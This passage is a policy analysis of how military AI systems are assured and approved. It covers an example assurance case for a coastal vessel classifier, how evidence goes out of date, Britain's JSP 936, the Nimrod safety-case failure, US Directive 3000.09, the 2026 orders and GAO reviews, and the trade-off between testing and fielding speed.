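The first subclaim passes on average. At 95% confidence, recall is at least about 93% and the rate of wrong flags is at most about 1.1%. When the sun was low, however, recall was 85% and could be as low as about 72%. The team making the case could run more trials in those conditions or exclude the hours around sunrise and sunset from the top claim, in which case officers will have to examine every contact themselves during those hours.

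The 30 faults show that the crew fails to take over in time for fewer than about 10% of such faults. The 60 approaches by unfamiliar boats involved only three types of boat, so for predicting what happens with a fourth type they are closer to three trials than to 60.

The argument also has to combine the subclaims. The classifier raises 99 false flags a month, and officers who reject 84% of them let through about 16. Officers use a flag only to send a drone for a closer look, so 16 wasted flights a month are tolerable. If they used flags to authorise attacks, the same figures would mean about 16 attacks a month on harmless vessels. The top claim therefore has to state how the flags will be used, as well as the conditions.

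None of the four subclaims covers the five hostile vessels a month that the classifier fails to flag. The commander can accept those misses in writing, or the navy can add a subclaim about checking unflagged contacts. The subclaims also depend on one another. If the classifier began to defer on many more contacts, officers would have less time for each flag, and the 84% figure would no longer apply.

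### The records behind each claim

To support the accuracy claim, testers have to record the light, weather, range and sensor for every trial and keep the images on which the classifier failed. They also have to record the exact versions of the model and the data, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the software now on the boat is the software that produced the 380 successes.

The record for the deferral claim should include the threshold, who set it and when, and how they weighed errors against deferrals. If an officer later lowers the threshold from 98% to 93% to reduce the workload, the result of 54 deferrals out of 60 no longer applies. The same file should hold the rule for resolving conflicts between camera and radar, including the default for each situation and who may change it.

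For the fallback, testers record each injected fault, how long it took to detect the fault and switch over, every false alarm, and the date of the last shift worked without the AI. For the claim about operators, they record the crew's experience, the length of the shift, the number of cases per hour, and the result for each planted error.

Once the system is in use, a field log adds disagreements between sources, overrides by officers and near misses. A near miss might be an order to intercept that the captain cancelled after a radio call showed that the vessel was a fishing boat. Each entry needs the time, the model version, what each source reported, what the crew did and, if anyone finds out, what the vessel was. Without the vessel's true identity, an override shows only that an officer disagreed with the classifier, not whether the officer was right. The repository of failures and near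 misses in the Senate committee's draft defence bill would have the same problem.

### How evidence goes out of date

Browne and Bailey point out that an AI system that was ready when it entered service can become "un-ready" later. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into use. An assurance case shows which claims a change affects, so testers do not have to repeat every test.

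| Change | Evidence in doubt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Accuracy, deferral and probably operator results | Repeat the old tests and add new ones before release |
| New camera or processor | Accuracy, speed and fallback | Repeat live trials on the new equipment |
| Different shipping traffic | Precision, calibration and workload | Label a sample of recent contacts and recalibrate |
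| New enemy disguise | Recall and deferral | Run trials against the disguise |
| An agent's memory fills up | Consistency between runs | Compare the agent with a frozen copy |
| New crews or longer shifts | Operator results | Repeat the planted-error trial |

Some of these changes, such as software updates, are announced. Others show up only in the field log, so the log needs numerical triggers for retesting. In a normal week the coastal classifier raises about 23 false flags. Suppose the rule is to retest whenever officers confirm at least 35 false flags in a week. If the false-flag rate doubles, the rule has a 96% chance of triggering a retest in the first week. It would also trigger one by chance about once every 18 months, which seems acceptable.

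Missed vessels are much harder to notice. Suppose a new disguise cuts recall from 95% to 80%, so the classifier misses 20 hostile vessels a month instead of five. If officers closely examined 300 of the roughly 9,800 unflagged contacts, they would have a 54% chance of finding none of the 20. Approvals therefore need an expiry date even when no trigger has gone off, so that somebody regularly tests the classifier by sending mock attack craft past the cameras.

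No formula gives the right interval. Six months might suit a quiet coast, but a war could make the evidence out of date in a week. When an approval expires, the navy can retest the system, restrict its use, return to manual work or extend the approval for a short time. Extensions will be tempting during a war, so the record should show who granted each one and why.

Releasing updates in stages limits the harm from a bad one. A new version could first run beside the old one for a week without showing its answers to the crew, then guide one patrol boat by day, and then guide the whole force. The first week would reveal crashes and many disagreements, but it would include only about 23 hostile vessels. Even if the new version found all 23, the navy could conclude only that its recall was above about 88%. The first subclaim requires 90%, so the navy would still need its larger test set.

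All of this requires one named person who is responsible for the approval and has the authority to order a retest or take the system out of use. Developers in that role would have a reason to delay reporting bad news, and members of a committee might each assume that another was reading the log.

### JSP 936 and American practice

Britain's main policy is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. It applies to AI from target recognition to personnel software, but leaves out common office tools when the risk from their output is low. Its public part does not demand a separate assurance case for every AI system. It does require teams to analyse the safety risks peculiar to AI and include them in the safety case for the wider system, such as a ship or an aircraft. It also makes several records and tests compulsory:

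- an ethical risk assessment at the start and after any change that alters the overall risk, with a rating that determines how senior the approving official must be
- the origin of the data, and version control over all data that affect the output
- information to accompany each model, including its assumptions, known errors and weaknesses
- tests across the operating envelope, at its edges and beyond it
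- tests of both old and new behaviour after an update, in case the model has lost an ability it used to have

The board of each main defence organisation must also send a senior official a yearly statement of "AI ethical assurance", backed by evidence that auditors can check. This statement also covers reliability and security, which are among the ministry's ethical principles. When a system passes from developers to users, a responsible officer in the receiving organisation must understand and accept the risk. Documents and images made with AI must be labelled as such, so that readers of something like the false report about a Chinese ship would know to check it.

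The United States covers similar records in several documents. The Pentagon's operational testing manual sets rules for test plans and datasets, while the Department of Defense guidebook on AI gives guidance to test teams. A Pentagon toolkit, Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, includes questions on whether programmes have budgeted for a traceability matrix and for "cards" that describe the data, model and system. It also covers routine audits and procedures for retiring a system. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes organising the US defence department's evidence around explicit claims, in three phases that prepare, establish and maintain assurance.

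The American documents give testers more help designing tests, while JSP 936 is clearer about what must accompany a model and who must sign a statement each year. However, JSP 936 sets no sample sizes, expiry dates or retest intervals. It requires teams to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate", and CSIS found that the ministry had not yet turned this requirement into concrete contract terms. A supplier could therefore meet its contract without providing the logs needed for monitoring.

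In its cover note, the Ministry of Defence described the directive as an "ideal end state" because many of the tools were still in development. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports that each of the ministry's component organisations has since nominated a senior officer for responsible AI. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the Defence AI Centre published a practitioners' handbook in 2026 with more detail on how to design and document systems. According to a summary on Pulse Augur, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow still concluded in June 2026 that the directive was a foundation that needed more methods, guidance and organisational capability.

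JSP 936 also bars the ministry's staff from adopting an AI system if the difficulty of assuring it creates too much risk for the intended use. US programmes could usefully copy this rule, because without it a team that cannot find good evidence may write a longer argument instead.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod's safety case had been completed the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the independent inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

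The fuel most likely came from an overflow during air-to-air refuelling. A duct carrying very hot air then ignited it. The designers had added the duct in about 1969 and the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, so the danger had existed for years. The Military Aviation Authority describes how far the safety case differed from the real aircraft.

| Statement in the safety case | The real aircraft |
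|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither |
| The hot-air duct operated only during engine start | It operated routinely in flight |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some parts had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 the operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight |

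People who flew or maintained Nimrods could probably have corrected most of these statements in an afternoon. None of them helped write the case, and few at the aircraft's base knew it existed. People could access the full case from only one computer terminal, at a site owned by the manufacturer, BAE Systems.

The review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how the case passed every check. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft, and deliberately did not disclose at the handover how much was unfinished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of the company's reports. The ministry's project team later rated the fire hazard as tolerable. Most of those involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years was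 "safe anyway", so the case became a box-ticking exercise. The case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the passage quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

A case for an AI system could go wrong in much the same way. The people writing it might count the camera and radar as independent although both rely on one ship register, or describe a deferral threshold that a crew changed months ago. They might take comfort from a model's millions of civilian users, as others did from 30 years of flying.

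The Nimrod failure supports two criticisms. One is that people prepared the safety case badly and nobody checked it. The other is that safety cases encourage bad work, because people who set out to prove that a system is safe will look for support and stop when they have enough. Haddon-Cave accepted parts of both criticisms, yet in a later speech he still called safety cases "invaluable tools" for managing risk. There is less evidence that they are than their long use might suggest. *Safety Cases* (2020) was still discussing how researchers could find out whether, and in what circumstances, the method works.

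### Keeping a case honest

In that speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) called for "risk cases" written in-house, with a major role for operators and maintainers. He wanted them to be succinct, accessible, proportionate and easy to understand. Calling them "risk cases" instead of "safety cases" matters because a team asked to show how it controls the risks has to list them first. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, includes the Nimrod shortcomings in its guide to safety cases.

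An independent reviewer has to read the evidence, understand it and be free to refuse approval. Appointing one is not enough, since the Nimrod had a reviewer. For AI, the role requires knowledge of both safety engineering and data science. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) says that auditors lack objective criteria for accepting an assurance case, so two auditors may reach different verdicts on the same case. Outside help may also be hard to hire, as techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* (2026) reports that both the supply of assurance services and the demand for them are limited.

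The owner could easily test whether a reviewer reads what they sign by planting five false statements in the reviewer's copy, such as a mention of a fire extinguisher that does not exist, and removing them afterwards. A reviewer with a 60% chance of catching each one would miss all five only about 1% of the time. If the reviewer reports none, the owner should find another reviewer.

Recording counter-evidence makes it harder for a team to present only the evidence that supports what it already believes. In the coastal case, the record should show the classifier's poor results when the sun is low beside its 95% average. The navy could also pay somebody outside the project to write the best argument for rejecting the classifier, and require the owner to answer it in writing. This takes time, so it makes more sense for a targeting system than for a tool that drafts leave rosters.

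Shorter cases are easier to challenge. Haddon-Cave had seen diagrams of safety arguments that were yards long, and thought their complexity gave false comfort. The records for an AI system will still be large, because they include thousands of test images and months of logs, but the summary can be short if it leads with the worst hazards and refers readers to the rest. An editor who cuts a case to ten pages should remove repetition before removing any doubts it records.

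Writing the case in-house is harder for AI than it was for the Nimrod. A maintainer can look at a duct and see that the insulation is missing, but a navy that buys a model may not know what data was used to build it. JSP 936 advises teams to consider access to data and algorithms when they write contracts. Without that access, the in-house team would have to copy the supplier's claims.

### Secrecy and access to the record

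A record of a system's weaknesses is useful to an enemy. Anyone who learned that the coastal classifier misses more vessels when the sun is low would know when to attack. JSP 936 therefore requires a model trained on classified data to be classified at least as highly as the data, and possibly higher if the data reveal more together than separately. In the public text, the phrase "extant internal policy" replaces references to internal rules. The second part of JSP 936, which contains the toolkit for ethical risk assessment, is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for a military ethics tool developed with Britain's defence laboratory.

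But the watch officer also needs to know about the low sun, so different readers could receive different versions of the record. A one-page sheet on the boat would list the envelope, the known failures and the steps for manual work. The independent reviewer would see everything. The public could learn facts that would not help an attack craft get past the camera: the system's general purpose, the date of its last test, whether an outside reviewer had read the full case and how many serious doubts remained open.

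Commercial secrecy creates a separate problem. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone* suggests that a supplier could protect its intellectual property by delivering its part of an assurance case as a module with hidden contents. This may work for a single component whose behaviour the navy can test from outside. It is riskier when two suppliers each deliver a sealed module for models that are supposed to check each other. Both models may have learned from the same mislabelled images, and only a reviewer with access to both modules could discover this before the models give the same wrong answer at sea.

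## Who must approve a system and who checks the tests

An assurance case does little good unless somebody with the power to refuse approval reads it. Directive 3000.09 names the officials who have that power over American autonomous weapons. Other offices are supposed to check the tests those officials rely on, but several are short of staff.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public version, replaced one from 2012. It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets an operator has selected. It does not apply to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons.

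The directive aims to prevent unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not intend to target. The term includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Developers must reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. The directive says this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never engaging anything. It gives no figure for an acceptable level, but assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds.

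This definition is better suited to a weapon that goes astray than to one that accurately hits a target people chose because of a bad record. At Minab, officers reportedly aimed at the building deliberately. They presumably did not mean to attack schoolchildren, so the strike probably counts as an unintended engagement, but no test of the missile would have revealed the outdated record.

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must go through realistic developmental and operational tests, however the department buys it. Testers must allow for an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures, and look for unexpected behaviour when the parts work together. For weapons with AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data.

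Testing continues after the first operational trials. Engineers must show, using automated tools where they can, that each later change has left the critical safety features intact. If a software update gives a drone a new mode, such as searching without a radio link, that mode needs its own tests. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for retesting. These rules would support the retest triggers that an assurance case needs, but they set no intervals or error rates.

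Operators need a display that shows which actions they must perform and which the system will perform, the system's status, and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The services must certify that operators have been trained in the weapon's capabilities and the rules for using it.

### Human judgement without approving every shot

The directive's best-known requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and much of the text explains how to get such a weapon approved.

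Before development starts, reviewers must confirm that the design allows for human judgement in the "planning and employment processes" for the weapon. A commander who sets limits in advance may therefore have exercised the required judgement hours before the weapon finds a target.

Officials sometimes describe a stricter rule than the directive contains. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a department statement that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require a human in the loop in the usual sense of the phrase, so the department may have been describing its practice or using the phrase loosely.

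Michael Horowitz ran the policy office responsible for the directive in 2023 and co-wrote the nine-country survey on automation bias. He told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

A flexible standard makes sense for a ship that has 33 seconds to stop a missile. But two reviewers can reach different conclusions about the same weapon, and outsiders cannot tell which of them applied the standard correctly. The result of a review therefore depends heavily on who the reviewers are and what evidence they see.

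### Which weapons need senior approval

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third approval comes from the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and from the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

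At the first review, reviewers examine the design, the risks to people and objects that are not targets, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. At the second, they check the test results, the operators' training, the monitoring arrangements and the final legal review. They also need evidence that engineers can quickly correct the weapon's bad behaviour once it is in use.

The Department of Defense directive exempts many weapons from these reviews, but not from testing. The invented examples below show how its definitions would apply.

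| System | Senior approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A missile homes in on a group of ships that an officer picked | No | The operator selected the target |
| A drone searches an area and attacks any tank of a listed model | Yes | Naming a model of tank does not count as selecting a target |
| A crewed warship's gun fires at incoming missiles, and a sailor can stop it | No | It is a supervised defence against objects |
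| The same gun fires, and nobody can stop it | Yes | The exemption requires supervision |
| A jammer chooses which enemy drones to jam | No | It uses non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment |
| Software ranks buildings, and an officer chooses which to strike | No | The officer selects the target, and the software may not count as a weapon |

The last example resembles the Maven Smart System and the planned Agent Network. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, cue and prioritise targets, as long as an operator decides which ones to engage. The directive sets no minimum time for that decision. A system that proposes 1,000 targets a day can therefore avoid senior review because an officer approves each one, even if the officer has little chance of catching a mistake.

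CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole "kill chain" as a weapon system, including the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike. The proposal addresses the right gap, but the department would have to decide where the chain begins. The Minab record was in a database that served many purposes, and three senior officials cannot review every database. They could reasonably start with software that presents a target to the person who approves strikes, and ask its owner to show where the data came from.

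A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. For example, a coastal drone would need new approval if the navy wanted to use it over a city. It is less clear when a classifier that engineers retrain every month would need new approval, because small changes between versions may add up to a large change over a year. A working group of officials from across the department can advise on such cases when a military service asks.

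The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, at the request of any of the four officials who conduct them. The waiver clause does not mention the testing requirements, which are in a separate section, so a weapon that skips the reviews should still go through the tests. The clause sets no expiry date, so a waiver could outlast the emergency.

### The orders of 2026

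Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 set a target of adopting leading models within 30 days of their release and created a board that can waive testing rules. The board can waive the department's own rules but not acts of Congress, and federal law requires major weapons programmes to complete initial operational testing before full production. That requirement does not cover a language model on a staff portal, so a waiver could remove much more of its testing.

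The strategy also changed what the department means by "responsible AI", which had referred to an approach for making AI safe and trustworthy. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the strategy specified that responsible AI should use models free from suppliers' policies that might limit lawful military uses. The dispute with Anthropic was about such policies. Removing them gives commanders more freedom but does not lower a model's error rate.

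In June, President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 ordered that Directive 3000.09 be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and then reviewed every year. The White House text calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, but does not specify whether the requirements for testing and senior approval should become stricter or looser. Arms Control Today describes the order as a rewrite, although the memorandum uses the word "update".

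No revised directive appears to have been published by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. It may be late, or the department may have finished it but not released it. The 2012 and 2023 versions were both public, so keeping a new one secret would break with practice. Under a law passed in 2023, the secretary must notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, so legislators may see a new version before the public does. Until a new version is public, the 2023 text is the best public guide to the rules.

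Outside experts disagree about how much the definitions should change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing ones, while CSIS wants a broader definition of a weapon. Better definitions would help with the monthly retraining problem and with targeting software, but only if someone has the time and skill to examine the evidence.

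NSPM-11 also called for standard methods of testing, evaluation, verification and validation by 3 October. The secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the director of national intelligence were to submit them to two White House officials for review. The memorandum provides for publishing them only "where appropriate", so some may stay secret.

Common test methods would let one service use another's results and make it harder for a programme to choose the test it is most likely to pass. The White House definition of robustness is also a good start, because it includes performance outside a system's intended operating conditions. Testers would need unfamiliar inputs to measure that. But the NSA specialises in intelligence and cybersecurity, and a method designed to detect tampering with a model will not show whether a tired watch officer can catch the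 model's errors. The memorandum separately calls for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

The new Autonomous Warfare Command will complicate the division of responsibilities. Hegseth announced it on 30 September to bring the military's drone programmes together. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command's planners want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and are due to discuss its buying powers with Congress by the end of December.

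Under the 2023 directive, the military services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies are responsible for testing weapons. If the new command buys its own drones, a revised directive should state who tests them. The command's purpose is to field drones quickly, so it should not make the final decision on whether they work.

### The offices that check the tests

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 to give the secretary of defense a judgement on new weapons that is independent of the services that want to buy them. The office wrote the manual that calls for test data the developers have never seen. Under the Department of Defense directive, it oversees the standards for realistic testing, approves test plans for major programmes, evaluates whether the weapons it oversees have met the standards, and decides what data to collect after weapons enter service.

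The office does not vote on autonomous weapons, but one of its staff sits on the working group that supports the three senior officials. The office therefore influences those officials mainly through the quality of its evidence.

In May 2025, Hegseth cut the office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, a reduction of 76%. He argued that some of its work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons. The office has since partly recovered. If the office oversaw 200 programmes, each civilian would cover fewer than two with 126 posts and nearly seven with 30. The services have their own operational testers, so the cut need not reduce the number of trials, but it leaves fewer people outside the services who can read a test plan closely enough to notice a missing condition, such as fog at night. AI adds to that work because each update can make earlier test results out of date.

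Developmental testing has a different problem. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, oversees developmental tests of autonomous weapons and is also one of the three officials who approve the start of development. In August 2025, the department put the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office under Michael's post as well, GAO reports. That office, which previously reported to the deputy secretary, leads both AI adoption and the responsible AI programme.

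One official is therefore responsible for adopting AI quickly, for the programme meant to keep it safe, and for overseeing many of its tests. This may settle disagreements faster. But when a bad test result threatens a deadline, the same official is accountable for both the result and the deadline. Within the department, the operational test office is the main check that does not report to this official.

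### What GAO found in ten projects

GAO's October 2026 report is the most recent outside look at how this works in practice. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one project each, including systems for recognising targets, processing surveillance and supporting tactical decisions. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow six "tenets" for responsible AI from a 2021 memo, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The same article gives the less reassuring answers:

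- Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.
- Four said that the project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

The first answer may be a good sign, since a team that finds risks before fielding is doing its job. The other four teams might have had safer projects or looked less hard for risks. The second answer is more troubling. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) says it means that none of the requirements for those four projects matched the tenets. Testers judge a system against its requirements, so a system could pass every test without anyone checking whether it meets the tenets.

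The third answer could mean that the official surveyed was the wrong person to ask, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But if nobody has planned or paid for monitoring by the time a system enters service, there may be no field log to show that its accuracy has fallen.

GAO's survey shows that these gaps exist in real projects, but ten projects out of 378 are too few to show how common they are. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, a result of three out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 7% to 65%.

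Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and do not have the force of a department instruction. A team building AI to process surveillance images might therefore ignore them without breaking a rule. The tenets have more force for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, because Directive 3000.09 requires AI in those weapons to be consistent with the department's ethical principles and with a 2022 plan that spells out the tenets.

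Oliverio (2026) also reported, in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, that the office that is supposed to help these teams had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. GAO thought the department was unlikely to fill the rest. Even if all three people spent 220 days a year solely on helping the 378 projects, each project would get less than two days of help a year.

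The council that coordinates responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. During that gap, four parts of the department ran into problems that they said collaboration would have helped solve. For example, Air Force officials building their own oversight system had trouble learning about other organisations' practices.

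GAO recommended that the department define the council's responsibilities and how often it meets, and deal with the shortage of staff. The department agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October, only eight days after the report came out.

### Congress and NATO

Some members of Congress want to put parts of Directive 3000.09 into law, partly because a defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote. The fail-safe requirement in the Senate committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would mostly give legal force to existing policy, since the directive already requires procedures for turning functions off. The proposed repository of failures and near misses would add more to existing policy. For example, a service that learned how its patrol drones misread fishing boats could warn another service before it made the same mistake.

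O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to a defense bill meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Its effect would depend on the final wording. Making a named commander responsible for what a weapon does would fit the current directive, but requiring a person to approve each use of lethal force would rule out some weapons that the directive allows. Congress was still working on the bill in early December 2026, so the provision was not yet law.

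Safeguards on the use of AI in nuclear launch are weaker than they were two years ago. A framework issued with President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum and its associated guidance. Its public text does not mention nuclear weapons, though it provides for a classified annex. A law from December 2024 still declares it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision, but it attaches no test or approval process to that policy. A firmer law could require a person to take each step needed for a launch. It could also cover the warnings that lead up to a launch, because a system with no ability to launch weapons, such as Petrov's satellites, can still give a false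 warning that could lead people to launch them.

NATO members have made similar promises but have fewer procedures for carrying them out. The alliance's AI strategy, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, commits them to six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The American principles are close to these, and both sets include the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

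NATO has no counterpart to the American senior review, and each member approves its own weapons. In 2022 NATO set up a review board and asked it to develop a certification standard for responsible AI, which could give allies a common format for evidence. Britain's JSP 936 is much more specific about records than the NATO principles. Two allies could therefore sign the same principles, test their classifiers to very different standards, and still combine the classifiers' outputs in a shared maritime picture.

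### Speed and independent testing

In a January speech at SpaceX, quoted by NPR, Hegseth argued that committees that take months or years are unacceptable in an AI race, and that moving too slowly is a bigger risk to national security than imperfect alignment. NSPM-11 adds that earlier administrations slowed adoption with needless bureaucracy while competitors fielded AI with little regard for human oversight. This is a serious argument, because troops without a new system go on using the old one, which also makes mistakes, and a model can be replaced before a slow test of it is finished.

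One argument for independent testing is that the people who build and buy a system have an incentive to pass it. They have deadlines, and they have already told their superiors that it will work. GAO also argues that good oversight can speed adoption, because troops will start using a system sooner if they trust it. Auto GCAS supports this, since it won pilots' trust largely by avoiding false alarms.

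*Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that GAO made 13 recommendations in December 2025 for updating the Pentagon's testing policies, partly so that troops could get weapons faster. Both sides want to change the rules, but they disagree about whether to redesign slow tests or let officials waive them.

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let *b* be the monthly benefit of having the new system and *t* the number of months a test takes. Let *q* be the chance that the system has a serious fault, *c* the chance that the test catches it, and *L* the loss if the fault reaches service. Testing before fielding is worth the delay when

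*qcL* > *bt*.

Suppose a new targeting tool would provide 10 units of benefit a month, and testing it takes two months, so the delay loses 20 units. If one such tool in ten has a serious fault that would do 1,000 units of harm, and the test catches half of those faults, testing prevents 50 units of harm on average, more than the delay loses. For a tool that drafts leave rosters, where a fault might do 100 units of harm, the same test prevents only 5 units on average, so the department should field the tool and fix any faults later.

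If the test of the targeting tool were cut to two weeks, the delay would lose 5 units. The test would be worth running even if it caught only one serious fault in ten, because it would then be worth 10 units. This favours running short tests on every new model, and longer ones for the most dangerous uses, over choosing between a full test and none.

Nobody knows *q* before testing, and estimates of it depend on who makes them. If the team that built the targeting tool believed that only 2% of such tools have a serious fault, it would value the two-month test at 10 units and ask for a waiver. An outside tester who had seen many similar tools fail might say 10% and insist on the test. The outsider could be too cautious, since testers get more blame for a fault they missed than for a delay they caused. That is a reason to record both estimates and compare them with what happens in service.

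For each waiver, the waiver board could record which test the programme skipped, who accepted the risk, and a date by which the programme must run the test or withdraw the system. It could also publish the number of waivers and how many of the systems that received them later failed, without naming any weapon. If very few failed, the case for skipping tests to field systems sooner would be much stronger.
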